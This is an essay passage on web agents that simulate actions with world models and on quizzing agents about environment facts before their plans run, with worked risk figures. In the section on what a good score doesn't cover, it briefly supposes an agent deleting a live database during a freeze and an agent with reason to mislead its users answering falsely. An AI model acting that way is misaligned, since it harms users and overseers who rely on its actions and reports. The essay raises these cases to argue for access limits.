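When a dry run isn't possible, a language model can predict the outcome. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2025) presents WebDreamer, a web agent that works this way. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. A model describes in words how the page would change after each one, and a model given another prompt scores how far that change would advance the task. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

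On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 18 to about 24 percent by predicting the results of actions before choosing one. An agent that actually tried different actions and then backtracked reached about 26 percent, but backtracking isn't always possible on a live website, where a click may submit an order. WebDreamer gets most of the benefit without trying actions on the site, though it still fails about three quarters of the tasks.

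In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues explain that these systems often predict only what changes, because a web page can run to thousands of tokens while a typical click alters just a few elements. In WebDreamer, descriptions of the change worked about as well as full pages for choosing the next action, but they deteriorated fastest when the agent simulated more steps ahead. Simulation is therefore more reliable for checking the next click than for approving a long plan.

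Later web agents use models trained for this purpose. Chae and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict descriptions of changes extracted from real pages. Using it raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena, another benchmark of simulated sites, from about 13 to about 17 percent. DynaWeb (2026), which the survey also describes, predicts the change and uses it to reconstruct the complete next page, so that a longer simulation can continue from there.

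These gains are in task success, so they don't show how many false beliefs the simulations caught. The difference matters when the same model plans and simulates. If Gemini CLI had simulated its file moves, it would probably have imagined the files arriving in the new folder, because it already believed that the folder existed. Simulation can help an agent that knows the relevant facts but hasn't thought through the consequences, but it can't correct a false belief about the starting state unless something else supplies the correct information. Checks with a separately trained predictor don't always help much either. In the online shopping tests in *From Word to World*, they helped GPT-4o but made little difference to the strongest agents.

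In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) proposes that agents should train and practise mostly in learned simulations when real actions are expensive or dangerous, such as when a computer agent could misuse a live account. Agents would then use the real world mainly to collect data and confirm results. She also suggests that the simulation should predict what each action costs, so that an agent can try cheap actions before expensive ones. Yang presents this as a position rather than a measured result. It depends on the simulation being accurate for rare and harmful actions, which logs of competent agents seldom contain.

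### What a screening quiz is worth

A user could also quiz an agent on the facts behind each plan and let only the plans that pass go ahead. Suppose 20 percent of plans rest on a false fact. The quiz flags 70 percent of these, but it also flags 10 percent of the sound plans. These are made-up figures for 1,000 plans:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest on a false fact | 140 | 60 | 200 |
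| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 plans that pass, 60 are still unsound, or about 7.7 percent. In general, if a share $b$ of plans is unsound, and the quiz flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the unsound share among the plans that pass is

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Passing the quiz reduces the risk that a plan is unsound from 20 percent to 7.7 percent, which may be enough for sorting files that have a backup but is not enough for deleting a database. The remaining risk also depends on how often the agent's plans are unsound to begin with. In an unfamiliar environment where half of the plans are unsound, 25 percent of those that pass a quiz with the same detection rates would still be unsound.

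The value of the quiz depends on what happens to the plans it flags. Suppose a person reviews each one and always recognises a false fact. The 220 reviews prevent 140 failures, so they are worthwhile if preventing one failure justifies more than about 1.6 reviews. If only 2 percent of plans were unsound, 112 reviews would prevent 14 failures, and preventing one failure would have to justify more than eight reviews.

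A second quiz helps only if its errors differ from the first quiz's. If the errors were independent, the second quiz would flag 42 of the remaining 60 unsound plans, leaving 18 among the 666 plans that pass both, or 2.7 percent. If both quizzes relied on the same incomplete log, the second might pass all 60 again. Checking a few facts directly against the system would probably help more than rewording the same questions.

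A tester could replace the made-up figures with measurements from an environment built from code. They would collect the agent's plans, compare the facts those plans rely on with the true state, and count how many sound and unsound plans the quiz flags. They should report the detection rate separately for irreversible steps, because a quiz that catches 70 percent of false facts overall might catch only the harmless ones.

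### What a good score doesn't cover

A quiz on the environment doesn't test what an agent is trying to do. An agent that knows which database is live can still delete it during a freeze, and an agent with a reason to mislead its users can answer falsely. Limiting the agent's access protects against both better than asking more questions about the system, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

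A score also describes the environment as it was at the time of the quiz. Suppose an agent knows all 12 facts behind a recurring job, and each fact has a 1 percent chance of changing on any given day. After a week, the probability that all 12 are unchanged is

$$0.99^{12 \times 7} \approx 0.43.$$

An agent that scored 100 percent would then have less than a 50 percent chance of still having a fully correct picture a week later, unless it had noticed the changes. A user can reduce the risk by repeating the quiz after software updates and having the agent record when it last confirmed each fact.

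A quiz leaves out facts that its designer didn't think of. A designer who tested Gemini CLI's knowledge of a user's folders might well have asked where each file was, but not what Windows does when a destination folder doesn't exist. Generating questions automatically from the environment's code helps in a text game, where the code contains every fact. No such complete source exists for a company's software or for the internet.

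The designer can also be wrong about the answer. Before July 2026, a quiz on Anthropic's security exercises might have asked "Can this machine reach the internet?" The people running the exercises believed that it couldn't, so they would have marked "no" as correct. A model would then have earned full marks for repeating the prompt and lost them for testing the connection and answering "yes". For facts that could lead to harm, the designer has to get the reference answer by measuring the system itself, even when everybody involved is sure of it.
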